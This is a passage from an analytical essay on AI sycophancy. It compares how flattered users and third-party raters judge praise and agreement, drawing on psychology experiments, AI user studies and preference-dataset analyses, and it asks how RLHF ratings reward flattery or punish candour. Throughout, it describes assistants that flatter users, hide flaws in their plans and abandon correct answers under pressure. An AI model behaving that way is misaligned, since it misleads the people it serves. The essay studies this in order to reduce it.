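Nothing in the sock business plan supports the compliment about a rare instinct for business. But the user may have already built two profitable companies and not mentioned them in the prompt, so the contractor reading it wouldn't know about them. In that case the user is right to find the compliment more credible than the contractor does, and it would be wrong to call the difference a bias.

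The target of praise can trust the speaker more than an observer does without either of them making an error. Suppose that half of all speakers are honest and praise only good plans, the other half praise every plan, and 30% of plans are good. An observer who can't judge the plan hears the speaker praise it. Out of 100 speakers, the 50 who praise every plan would give praise, and so would 15 of the 50 honest ones, so the chance that this speaker is honest is 15 in 65, or 23%. A target who knows that the plan is good learns nothing about the speaker from the praise, because both kinds of speaker would have given it, and so stays at 50%.

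A target who knows that the plan is bad, however, can be certain that the speaker is a flatterer. Experimenters usually give everyone in the flattery condition the same scripted praise, whether or not they deserve it. If 30% of the targets have good plans, average trust among targets is 0.3 × 50%, or 15%, which is lower than the observers' 23%. Accurate self-knowledge would therefore make targets as a group more suspicious than observers.

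Targets would be more trusting on average only if over 46% of them thought their plans were good. This could happen without vanity if observers underrated the plans, or if the compliment was vague enough to be true of most people. It could also happen because targets overrate themselves. Scientific American points to the above-average effect, in which most people consider themselves better than average at things like driving. An experimenter can't tell from average ratings whether targets are relying on private knowledge alone or on private knowledge mixed with vanity. To find out, the experimenter would have to score the work independently and check whether the extra liking comes mainly from targets who had earned the praise.

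So users' better information about themselves can explain why a particular user is right to welcome a particular compliment, but it doesn't easily explain an average gap in scripted experiments. Unlike the other explanations, it implies a drawback of third-party rating, since a contractor who marks down every compliment the prompt doesn't support will mark down some that are true.

### When targets become suspicious

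Flattered people aren't always trusting, and the exceptions help in judging the explanations. Customers often react badly to flattery from someone trying to sell them something. In the 2007 sunglasses experiments by Main, Dahl and Darke, the buyers were all university students, according to the University of British Columbia. The clerks flattered them before the purchase in one experiment and after it in another. In a third, the control, the clerks chatted with them instead, Florida State University reports. Fujiwara and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that flattery can damage trust in the speaker and willingness to buy.

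The paper's title calls this a "sinister attribution error", meaning that people assume a bad motive when the situation gives them little reason to. It also refers to deliberative and automatic bases of suspicion. If suspicion can be automatic, people will sometimes suspect a flatterer even when their minds are busy, which counts against mental load as a complete explanation. Shoppers have years of practice with salespeople, but people may have less with AI assistants, whose motives, if they have any, are harder to see than a clerk's.

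Power can have a similar effect. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) assigned 121 students to be the boss, subordinate or equal of a partner who didn't exist. Bosses believed they controlled raffle money and bonus research credits and would evaluate their partner. Each student wrote about whether their personality was like a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and a computer sent back warm praise in the partner's name. The students then rated how much the praise was due to outside causes, such as "S/he wants me to like her/him", and how much to their own qualities, such as creative ability. The researchers subtracted the second score from the first to measure how much the students discounted the praise. Bosses discounted it more than subordinates or equals did, and they attributed more negative traits to the partner than subordinates did.

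A second experiment, with 140 students, added neutral feedback in which the partner called the essay "fine". Bosses also discounted this feedback more than subordinates did, so their dismissiveness wasn't specific to praise. But they thought less of the partner than subordinates did only after praise. The researchers describe this as praise backfiring, but they were comparing bosses with subordinates. A boss who thinks less of a flatterer than a subordinate does might still prefer the flatterer to someone who calls their essay "fine". A person choosing between two AI responses is likewise comparing one response with another.

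The user an assistant is addressing resembles the boss in one respect, since their ratings help decide how the assistant will behave. But probably few users think of an assistant as trying to get a good rating, so they have little reason to share the boss's suspicion. They might become warier if they learned how ratings are used in training.

Praise can also conflict with a person's low opinion of themselves. Self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is negative. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, pooled the studies that tested this motive against the wish for praise. According to Seih and colleagues' (2013) summary, people with negative self-views felt better after positive evaluations than after negative ones, but judged the evaluations that matched their self-views to be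 more accurate.

Ayduk and colleagues, in *Consistency over flattery*, call that conclusion premature because the research behind it relied on what people said they felt. They argue that less conscious reactions and behavior reveal a pull toward consistency too. This seems to conflict with Chan and Sengupta's finding that self-criticism made people's quick reactions to flattery warmer. Both may be right if spending a few minutes on a personal flaw makes people want reassurance, while people with a settled low opinion of themselves find it hard to accept.

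The wording of a rating form matters because people's feelings about flattery can differ from their judgments of it. A user who doubts their own ability might enjoy the compliment about their business instinct and also think it wrong. Asking whether they liked the response would tend to record the enjoyment, while asking whether it was accurate would tend to record the doubt.

### What each explanation predicts

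All four explanations predict that third-party raters will usually reward a compliment less than the addressed user does, so using third-party raters may help even if we don't know which explanation is right. The predictions differ more for delays and warnings. In this table, the delayed rater is the addressed user rereading the response several days later, and the warned rater is the addressed user after being told that some responses flatter. The entries are inferences from the experiments above.

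| Explanation | Third-party rater | Delayed rater | Warned rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to think well of oneself | Lower reward, because the praise is about someone else | Little change while the user still cares about the work | Stricter considered judgments, but much the same quick reactions |
| Liking returned for liking | Lower reward, because the warmth is for someone else | Somewhat lower reward as the warmth of the exchange fades | Lower reward if the user stops taking the warmth as real |
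| Mental load | Lower reward if the rater has time to think | Lower reward, because the user no longer has a conversation to manage | Much lower reward, because the warning prompts the missing thought |
| Better self-knowledge | Lower reward, including for some praise that is true | Little change, because the user knows the same facts | Less trust in the assistant, but little change in which praise the user thinks is true |

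## Pooled studies of ingratiation and ratings

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. It can also compare average results between groups of studies, such as those in which the target did the rating and those in which an observer did. Most experiments on the target-observer gap were too small to measure it well, so pooling them is the obvious way to estimate its size.

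### The average effect of ingratiation

In 1996, Gordon pooled studies in which the judge was either the target of the ingratiation or an observer. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much the judge liked them. Both effects varied with whether the judge was a target or an observer, the judge's gender, the tactic, the setting, how transparent the ingratiation was, and whether it was directed at a superior, an equal or a subordinate.

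A supervisor can therefore like a flatterer more without thinking much better of their work. People who rate an AI response probably make both judgments at once, because they are evaluating a piece of work and may also like or dislike its manner.

*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a blog post that summarizes Gordon's tables, counts 69 studies and gives the effect of each tactic as d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Flattery had the largest effect of the broad tactics (d = 0.31), followed by agreeing with the person (0.23), while doing favors barely helped (0.05). If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen rating of a flatterer is higher than a randomly chosen rating of someone who didn't flatter about 59% of the time. This is close to the invented 60-to-40 split in the sock business example,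 although one person comparing two otherwise identical responses might well choose differently. Two narrower tactics, modesty (0.77) and apologizing for poor performance (0.59), had larger effects than flattery. An assistant that apologizes as soon as a user objects to a correct answer may benefit from the same reaction.

Ingratiation worked less well when people noticed it. It also worked much less well in the field than in the laboratory, and its average effect in the field was negative. But the post's author points out in a comment that the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon accounted for transparency, and suggests that people may see through a close coworker more easily than a stranger.

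### Ratings by interviewers and by onlookers

*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) gives separate figures for targets and observers. It covers impression management, which includes ingratiation and anything else people do to control how others see them. Peck and Levashina searched nine management and organizational psychology journals for work published from 1990 to 2015, and found 18 usable articles with 42 effect sizes and a total sample of 8,635. They didn't search the journals that published Vonk's and Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, so their results are separate evidence.

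They divided the tactics into self-focused ones, such as self-promotion, and other-focused ones. Other-focused tactics include flattery, agreement and favors, but also bargaining and appeals to higher authority, so the category is close to ingratiation but not identical.

Peck and Levashina set out two opposite predictions about whether interviewers or observers would be more susceptible. Interviewers might be too busy running the conversation to separate a candidate's charm from their qualifications, as the mental-load explanation implies. Or taking part might keep them more alert than someone who only watches, and so better at filtering out the charm.

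The averages favored the mental-load prediction. The table gives the correlations between candidates' use of each tactic type and their interview ratings, with 95% intervals in parentheses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that, of two candidates picked at random, the one who used the tactic more gets the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with about 53% for a correlation of 0.09.

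| Tactics | Target rates | Observer rates | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35), 23 samples | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29), 8 samples | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Self-focused | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40), 15 samples | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.46), 4 samples | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Other-focused | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33), 8 samples | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13), 4 samples | 0.12 | 1.8 |

Peck and Levashina based their conclusion on the first row, where the correlation was statistically significant for targets but not for observers. That isn't enough to show that the two groups differ, because an imprecise estimate can be non-significant even when the true correlations are the same. The gap between the correlations has to be compared with its own margin of error. Peck and Levashina don't make this comparison, but readers can make it from the intervals they report.

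A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so for other-focused tactics the standard error is 0.24/3.92, or 0.061, for targets and 0.09/3.92, or 0.023, for observers. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.061² + 0.023²), or about 0.065. Dividing the gap of 0.12 by 0.065 gives the z of 1.8 in the table, a little short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. For all tactics together, the standard error is about 0.10 and z is 1.6. If targets and observers responded alike, chance would produce gaps this large about 7% of the time for other-focused tactics and 10% of the time for all tactics. Targets and observers therefore probably respond differently, but the evidence isn't firm.

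### How much do observers reward?

Observers probably reward ingratiation a little, as they did on average in Cavazza's experiments, but the four samples on other-focused tactics, with 396 people in all, can't rule out zero. The observers' interval of 0.04 to 0.13 lies entirely above zero, but it is probably too narrow. It was calculated from the scatter among the four correlations, which is about half what chance alone should have produced, probably by luck. An interval based on ordinary sampling error runs from about −0.02 to 0.20, and z for the gap falls to about 1.4.

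Peck and Levashina also corrected their correlations for unreliable measurement, which tends to make relationships look weaker than they are. The correction raised the targets' figure more than the observers'. Without it, the correlations for other-focused tactics are 0.15 for targets and 0.08 for observers, a gap of 0.07, which is about the size of its standard error. Correcting makes sense for estimating how closely ingratiation and judgment are related, but a reward model learns from the ratings people actually give, errors included.

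With or without the correction, observers responded about half as strongly as targets. This matches the earlier assumption that third-party raters would like the sock business compliment half as much as addressed users do. But the data are also compatible with observers not responding at all, or responding as strongly as targets.

Knowing a flatterer well doesn't seem to help people resist flattery much. When supervisors rated employees' job performance, the correlation with self-focused tactics was only 0.09, compared with 0.30 when interviewers rated candidates. Peck and Levashina had expected self-promotion to work less well on supervisors, who have already seen how competent an employee is. But other-focused tactics correlated at 0.28 with supervisors' ratings, at least as high as the 0.21 for interviewers. The 0.28 comes from only three samples, and employees may find it easier to be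 pleasant to a boss who already thinks well of them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that users will stop rewarding an assistant's compliments once they are used to the assistant.

The effect also appeared when the interviews had real consequences. Other-focused tactics correlated with ratings at 0.20 in interviews for actual jobs, compared with 0.15 in mock interviews and experiments. This conflicts with the negative average for field studies in Gordon's data, though the two analyses cover different tactics, outcomes and decades.

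### Other possible causes of the gap

Peck and Levashina compared one group of studies with another, instead of having targets and observers judge the same episode, so the groups may have differed in ways other than who did the rating.

Correlations averaged 0.36 for candidates already in the labor market and 0.15 for students, a larger difference than the one between targets and observers. Peck and Levashina didn't analyze the two factors together, so part of the difference between targets and observers could arise because targets rated more of the candidates in the labor market.

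In the worst case, the mix of candidates would explain more than half of the 0.16 gap in the table. If the rater's position made no difference, and all 1,162 experienced candidates were among the 2,658 whom targets rated, targets would average about 0.24 and observers 0.15, a gap of 0.09. For other-focused tactics, the same assumptions yield a gap of only about 0.03, a quarter of the 0.12 in the table, because those samples included few experienced candidates and their results were closer to the students' (0.25 against 0.14). The mix of candidates is therefore a much weaker objection to the gap for other-focused tactics, which is the one that bears on flattery.

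Candidates also used less impression management in studies where observers did the rating (an average score of 3.84) than in studies where targets did (4.63). If the candidates rated by observers also differed less from one another, observers had less variation to respond to.

Liking could also cause ingratiation. An interviewer who likes a candidate early on may draw out more warmth and agreement, then give a high rating because of that same liking. This would raise the correlation for interviewers but not for observers, who can't influence how the candidate behaves. Experiments with scripted flattery avoid this problem.

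Self-focused tactics, such as boasting, also impressed interviewers more than observers. The gap was 0.17, at least as large as the gap for other-focused tactics, but it is very uncertain (z = 1.0). The interviewer's wish to think well of themselves can't explain this gap, because a candidate who boasts isn't praising the interviewer. If the gap is real, it points to mental load or differences between the studies, which could also account for some of the gap for other-focused tactics.

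This makes it hard to apply the figures to AI feedback. A user reading an assistant's response at leisure has far fewer demands on their attention than an interviewer, so interviews may overstate the gap between addressed users and third-party raters. But they could also understate it. In Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, the gap closed when the flatterer's motive was obvious. A job candidate's motive is just as obvious, but an assistant's usually isn't.

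### One person asks, another rates

Peck and Levashina suggest that if impression management contaminates interview ratings, employers might get more accurate ones by having one person ask the questions and another rate the candidate. In some interviews, an observer in the room already does the rating. Using third-party raters for AI responses applies the same idea.

The suggestion depends on the job, because impression management may be relevant to it. A sales candidate who charms the interviewer has shown a skill the employer needs, so the interviewer isn't wrong to give credit for it. An employer would have to decide whether the job requires that skill before judging whether the observer's lower correlation was an improvement.

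Even for jobs where charm is irrelevant, a lower correlation between ingratiation and ratings doesn't prove that observers are better judges. Ratings assigned by coin toss would have no relationship to ingratiation. Observers might also miss useful information because they can't ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. Peck and Levashina didn't test whether separating the roles makes ratings more accurate. A good test would have the interviewer and a silent observer rate the same interviews, then compare both sets of ratings with how well the people hired did the job. Using the same interviews would also remove the differences between studies that make the present gap hard to interpret.

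Even that test would be only a rough guide to how third parties rate AI responses. Candidates usually want to impress everyone in the room, so a silent panel member is partly a target too. A contractor reading a stranger's chat is more detached and might respond less to the flattery.

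## Experiments in which people rate flattery from computers

People who flatter usually want something, so listeners have reason to be wary. Because a computer has no such motive, it wasn't obvious how people would react to its flattery. Fogg and Nass tested this in 1997, in *Silicon Sycophants*, with a guessing game in which a computer praised the player's contributions. Some players knew beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with what they typed. They still felt better and rated the computer more highly than players who got plain feedback, and they reacted much like players who believed the praise was sincere.

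Every player was the target of the praise, so the experiment couldn't test whether people judge flattery differently when it is aimed at someone else. Nearly thirty years later, this is still the main gap in the evidence. No published experiment appears to have asked both the users being flattered and outside raters to judge the same AI responses. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, call for such a comparison and suspect that outsiders would be less favorable. For now, the two groups can only be compared across separate studies.

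### The nearest thing to a direct test

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had users and outsiders rate the same AI conversations, but they studied style, not flattery. Crowd workers held conversations of about ten turns with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, either about an emotional experience of their own or about a factual topic such as the piano. Some of the chatbots had instructions to match the user's way of speaking. Each user then rated, out of five, how much they liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. For 96 of the 314 conversations, the researchers also had three outsiders answer the same questions as if they were the user.

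Users who felt that the chatbot talked like them liked the conversation much more, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. The outsiders' ratings of similarity were only weakly related to how much users liked the conversation, and not clearly related to the users' own ratings of similarity. Echoing someone's style is a mild way to please them, so users may have been responding to something that outsiders couldn't detect even when they imagined themselves in the conversation. But users may instead have said that the chatbot talked like them because they enjoyed the conversation. The outsiders also agreed so little with one another (an alpha below 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement) that their ratings couldn't have predicted much.

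These ratings provide no evidence that people rate their own conversations more kindly than role-playing outsiders do. In the factual conversations, users gave an average of 3.96 for liking and outsiders gave 3.56, but the two averages cover different sets of conversations. The researchers picked conversations for the outsiders so that each similarity score from 1 to 5 appeared about equally often. Because users had mostly given high scores in the factual setting, this brought in more of the conversations they had disliked. A rough adjustment using the 0.67 correlation suggests that users would have averaged about 3.4 or 3.5 on the outsiders' selection, no higher than the outsiders' own average. In the emotional conversations, the two averages were nearly equal before any adjustment (3.47 for users and 3.50 for outsiders).

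### Imagined quarrels and real ones

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison between role-playing raters and users addressed directly, this time on sycophantic advice. It found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to return to it, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

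The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives detailed ratings from two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 804 people read a dilemma from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They imagined being the poster, then read an AI response that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds, so any flattery was aimed at them. The researchers instructed the AI to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified.

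The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were with the sycophantic AI than with the other one.

| Measure | Role-playing raters | Addressed users |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
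| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

On the first four measures, the ones that resemble feedback, role-playing raters favored the sycophantic AI about as much as users the AI addressed directly. If this holds up, a company that asks contractors to imagine they wrote the prompt may end up with most of the reward for sycophancy that it hoped to avoid. But the two experiments differed in much more than the rater's position. The role-players read a single reply about a dilemma in which the poster was clearly at fault, whereas the users had a long conversation about a more ambiguous one. These differences could have hidden a real gap between the two groups, in either direction.

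The role-players' beliefs about the conflict changed more than the users' did, perhaps because the role-players had only read a few paragraphs about it, while the users could remember what had happened. People's ratings of a response evidently don't correspond to how much it influences them.

Participants called the sycophantic AI objective as often as they did the non-sycophantic AI, Stanford reports, perhaps because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This reply is much harder to recognize as flattery than a compliment about a rare instinct for business.

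These ratings may not be a reward for flattery. In the live experiment, the comparison AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Users may have liked the sycophantic AI, or they may have disliked hearing from the other one that they had behaved badly. The experiment had no neutral AI, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

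### Rewarding flattery or punishing disagreement

Whether users have raised one score or lowered the other doesn't affect the reward model in a single comparison, because the gap between the two scores is the same. It does affect the model when there are three kinds of response.

Suppose the assistant can answer the sock business question in three ways. The blunt answer says the plan will lose money on every customer, the soft answer mentions the problem only in passing, and the gushing answer is just as soft but adds the compliment. If users only punish disagreement, the blunt answer might score 0 and the other two 0.8 each. An assistant that started out equally likely to give any of the three would, after training with β = 0.1, almost never give the blunt answer and would give the other two equally often. If users also reward the compliment, and the gushing answer scores 1.2, it becomes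 about 55 times as common as the soft one.

Both kinds of user teach the assistant to hide the problem, but only the second kind also teaches it to praise excessively. A company with users of the first kind could remove every compliment from its training data and still get an assistant that won't tell people their plan is bad.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate. The soft-sycophantic version validated users but could gently raise concerns, and the hard-sycophantic version put agreement above accuracy. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. The model's replies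 were addressed to the participants themselves.

The objective assistant got the worst ratings. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful and 0.5 to 0.6 points less satisfying than each of the other three. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. But the added sycophancy did not detectably improve ratings. The reported differences imply that the hard-sycophantic assistant scored 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction.

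This looks like the pattern for users who punish disagreement, and it appeared even though the objective assistant wasn't hostile. But users may instead reward sycophancy only up to the baseline's level, which was already quite high. The baseline sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral assistant would score about 50%. Baseline satisfaction also averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores.

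When a user said that they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's comments became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than the hard-sycophantic version's (90%) and much more often than the objective version's (65%). The extra instructions to be sycophantic mainly made the assistant give in more often. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic version, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 81.9% for the objective one. People in the policy discussions never saw those errors, so their ratings don't show that they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

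Naveed and Fain also had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revise them after getting feedback from one of the four assistants. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for people with the others. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, as graded by an AI. The satisfaction, respect and trust results come from the policy discussions, where nobody's own work was being reviewed, so they may understate how much people mind criticism of something they wrote.

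### More sycophancy than the market supplies

A much larger experiment also found that people did not reward sycophancy added to an ordinary chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest some savings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted for a few minutes with a baseline chatbot, and for others with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. They rated how useful and enjoyable each chat was, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For a random 1% of participants, one of those choices counted.

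These were addressed users, and each of them met both kinds of chatbot. In the average baseline conversation, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favored the user's leaning, and the extra instructions increased this to 77%. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The differences are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations the margins of error are tiny too, so there is little room for even a small reward. (Users' preference for GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o was nearly three times as large on usefulness.)

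Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want. Their baseline chatbot was somewhat more sycophantic than most of the 102 other models they checked, and their more sycophantic version exceeded all of them. They didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so they can't say whether users would have liked it less.

The more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Users may have enjoyed the extra validation but disliked getting less information, and the two reactions may have roughly canceled out. In the sock business example, both responses contain the same information, so evaluators could still reward the compliment. The decisions were also impersonal, and people have less pride at stake when dividing $3 than when presenting a business plan they have spent a year on.

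### Agreement, compliments and tone

Some of the apparent conflict among these studies may come from treating sycophancy as one thing. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment that varied agreement and compliments separately. People discussed autonomous vehicles with a chatbot that either shifted toward their opinion or kept its own, and was either complimentary or neutral. Although the compliments were aimed at them, people became skeptical when the chatbot both adopted their view and complimented them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery increased trust.

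This fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that targets stopped trusting a salesperson once the motive was obvious. A chatbot that changes its position and compliments the user in the same reply makes its motive obvious. Response A in the sock business example keeps all its criticism, so the user may have less reason to suspect it.

Tone may also explain part of the penalty for disagreement. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so they can't say which of the two users disliked. For their role-playing raters, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a machine-like and a friendly style. Their coefficients suggest that taking the poster's side raised trust in the AI's morals by about 0.6 points in the machine-like style and by almost nothing in the friendly one. It raised the likelihood of using the AI again by about 0.8 points in the machine-like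 style and 0.3 in the friendly one. These differences between styles only just reached statistical significance, so they need to be replicated. If they hold, an assistant could avoid much of the penalty for disagreeing by being warmer about it, which would be better for it to learn than agreeing.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people offered a choice of AI styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. They seem to have been drawn to warmth as well as wanting to avoid criticism.

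The available results fit a pattern in which users rate an assistant lower for being less agreeable than usual, but little or no higher for being more agreeable. For a company whose assistant is already fairly agreeable, user ratings would then discourage candor more than they encourage extra flattery.

This also complicates the case for third-party raters. The experiments on human flatterers showed a gap between how targets and observers react to praise. A contractor has no pride invested in the sock business and may well mind criticism of it less than the user does, but the gap for criticism could be larger or smaller than the gap for praise.

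### Readers of other people's conversations

To build a questionnaire that measures sycophancy, Rehani and colleagues had third-party raters read a conversation between a user, labeled A, and a chatbot, labeled B, and then answer questions about B. In two of their studies, with 291 and 295 raters, the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. The answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting A's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

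Readers' other opinions of the chatbot depended on which of the three they saw in it. The table gives correlations from the two studies.

| What readers saw in the chatbot | Trust | Quality of information | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |
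| Sycophancy overall | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.11, −0.11 | −0.01, −0.01 |

Readers seem to have disliked fawning, liked enthusiasm and been indifferent to agreement. The negative figures for obsequiousness are partly due to how the questions were worded. One item asks whether B "showed excessive flattery", and a reader who calls flattery excessive has already disapproved of it. A reader who disliked the chatbot for some other reason might also have been quicker to call it a flatterer. The indifference to agreement is more informative because those items are worded neutrally.

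The study in the bottom row and Cheng and colleagues' live experiment both compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged the user. In the live experiment, users rated the sycophantic chatbot 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Among the third-party readers in the other study, perceived sycophancy correlated slightly negatively with information quality and did not correlate with intention to use the chatbot. This difference is what a target-observer gap would produce, and it is the best sign so far that one exists for AI responses.

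It is still weak evidence. The conversations, topics and questions were different, and a correlation across readers isn't the same as a difference between two chatbots. Readers could have preferred the sycophantic chatbot on average while those who found the flattery excessive rated it lower, and the two tendencies would cancel in the overall figure.

The role-playing raters in Cheng and colleagues' other experiment behaved like the addressed users, not like these readers. People may reward sycophancy less when they read a conversation as outsiders, and imagining themselves as the user may reverse that. The studies weren't designed to test this, but if so, it would matter a great deal for the instructions a company gives its raters.

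### Missing the sycophancy altogether

Rehani and colleagues' readers easily told the two chatbots apart. In the first of the two studies, the sycophantic chatbot's average sycophancy score was 2.3 standard deviations higher, so a randomly chosen reader of that chatbot would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 95% of the time. But the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to flatter, and the questionnaire asked about flattery by name.

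Outsiders do worse when the flattery is subtler. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once in its default manner, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made its answers more comforting, but compared with the default, it was more likely to endorse the poster's view of who was to blame when answering as a friend and less likely when answering as a therapist.

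Lay readers, who were third parties to the posts, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, though they correctly recognized 86% of the responses that had none. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, so they didn't visibly reward or penalize endorsement. But the friend and therapist differed in other ways, such as how often they offered another interpretation of events, so the equal ratings don't isolate the effect of endorsement. Contractors without special training probably resemble these lay readers. If so, replacing users with contractors as raters could remove a bias toward sycophancy without adding raters who recognize it.

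People who are talking to the chatbot themselves may notice even less. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on a problem-solving task with both a high-sycophancy and a low-sycophancy chatbot, without being told to expect a difference. Only seven noticed one and described it in terms related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Many others noticed a difference but attributed it to their own prompts or their knowledge of the subject. One said that being immersed in the task made the two chatbots seem the same, as the mental-load explanation predicts. These users answered open questions, whereas Rehani and colleagues' readers had a list of sycophantic behaviors, so the studies don't show how much of the contrast comes from whether the rater was the one talking to the chatbot.

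*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on people seeking advice about personal conflicts. One only identified the assistant as an AI, another disclosed that it was sycophantic, and the third also described the effects of sycophancy. The labels changed how users saw the AI, but none meaningfully increased their willingness to repair the relationship or reduced their belief that they were in the right. Chan and Sengupta's shoppers similarly recognized the store's flattery but were still drawn to its coupon. If users who saw a label rated a sycophantic assistant lower, their ratings might be better training data, but they wouldn't show that the users had resisted its advice.

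## What preference datasets reward when different people do the rating

Experiments show how people react to sycophancy that researchers have set up. Preference data usually come from raters who had no reason to think about sycophancy, and several teams have searched the data for signs that raters favored the more agreeable response. Differences between datasets are not necessarily evidence of a target-observer gap, even though different groups of people rated them.

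### Matching what the user believes

Sharma and colleagues made an early attempt, using 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the public version of the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to what the user believed. A feature scored +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then predicted the worker's choice from all the features at once:

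P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)))

φ is the score on a feature and α is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward split by feature, so each weight is the reward for one feature when the two responses score equally on the others.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of the workers' choices. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out parts of the data or dropped other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. No feature changed the win probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal to the alternative would win at most about 56% of the time. That corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Workers also favored truthful responses.

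This analysis has a single weight for agreement, whether the user is right or wrong, so a response gets the same credit for agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 as for agreeing that it is 6. The separate weight for truthfulness doesn't show whether workers treated the two cases differently. GPT-4 also had to consider the user's preferences along with their beliefs, so suggesting lentils to a vegetarian could have counted as a match. The result shows that workers liked responses that fit the user, but some of that fit was surely helpful.

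### Comfort and hedging

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy where the user has stated no belief to agree with. They drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image people want to maintain in front of others. A response can protect the user's face by comforting them (validation), hedging instead of giving clear advice (indirectness), or leaving a doubtful assumption in the question unchallenged (framing). GPT-4o labeled each behavior as present or absent, and its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

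For 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation, and 47% and 41% for indirectness. All four differences were statistically significant. The rates for framing did not differ significantly in either set (18% and 19% for the advice requests, and 55% for both preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF).

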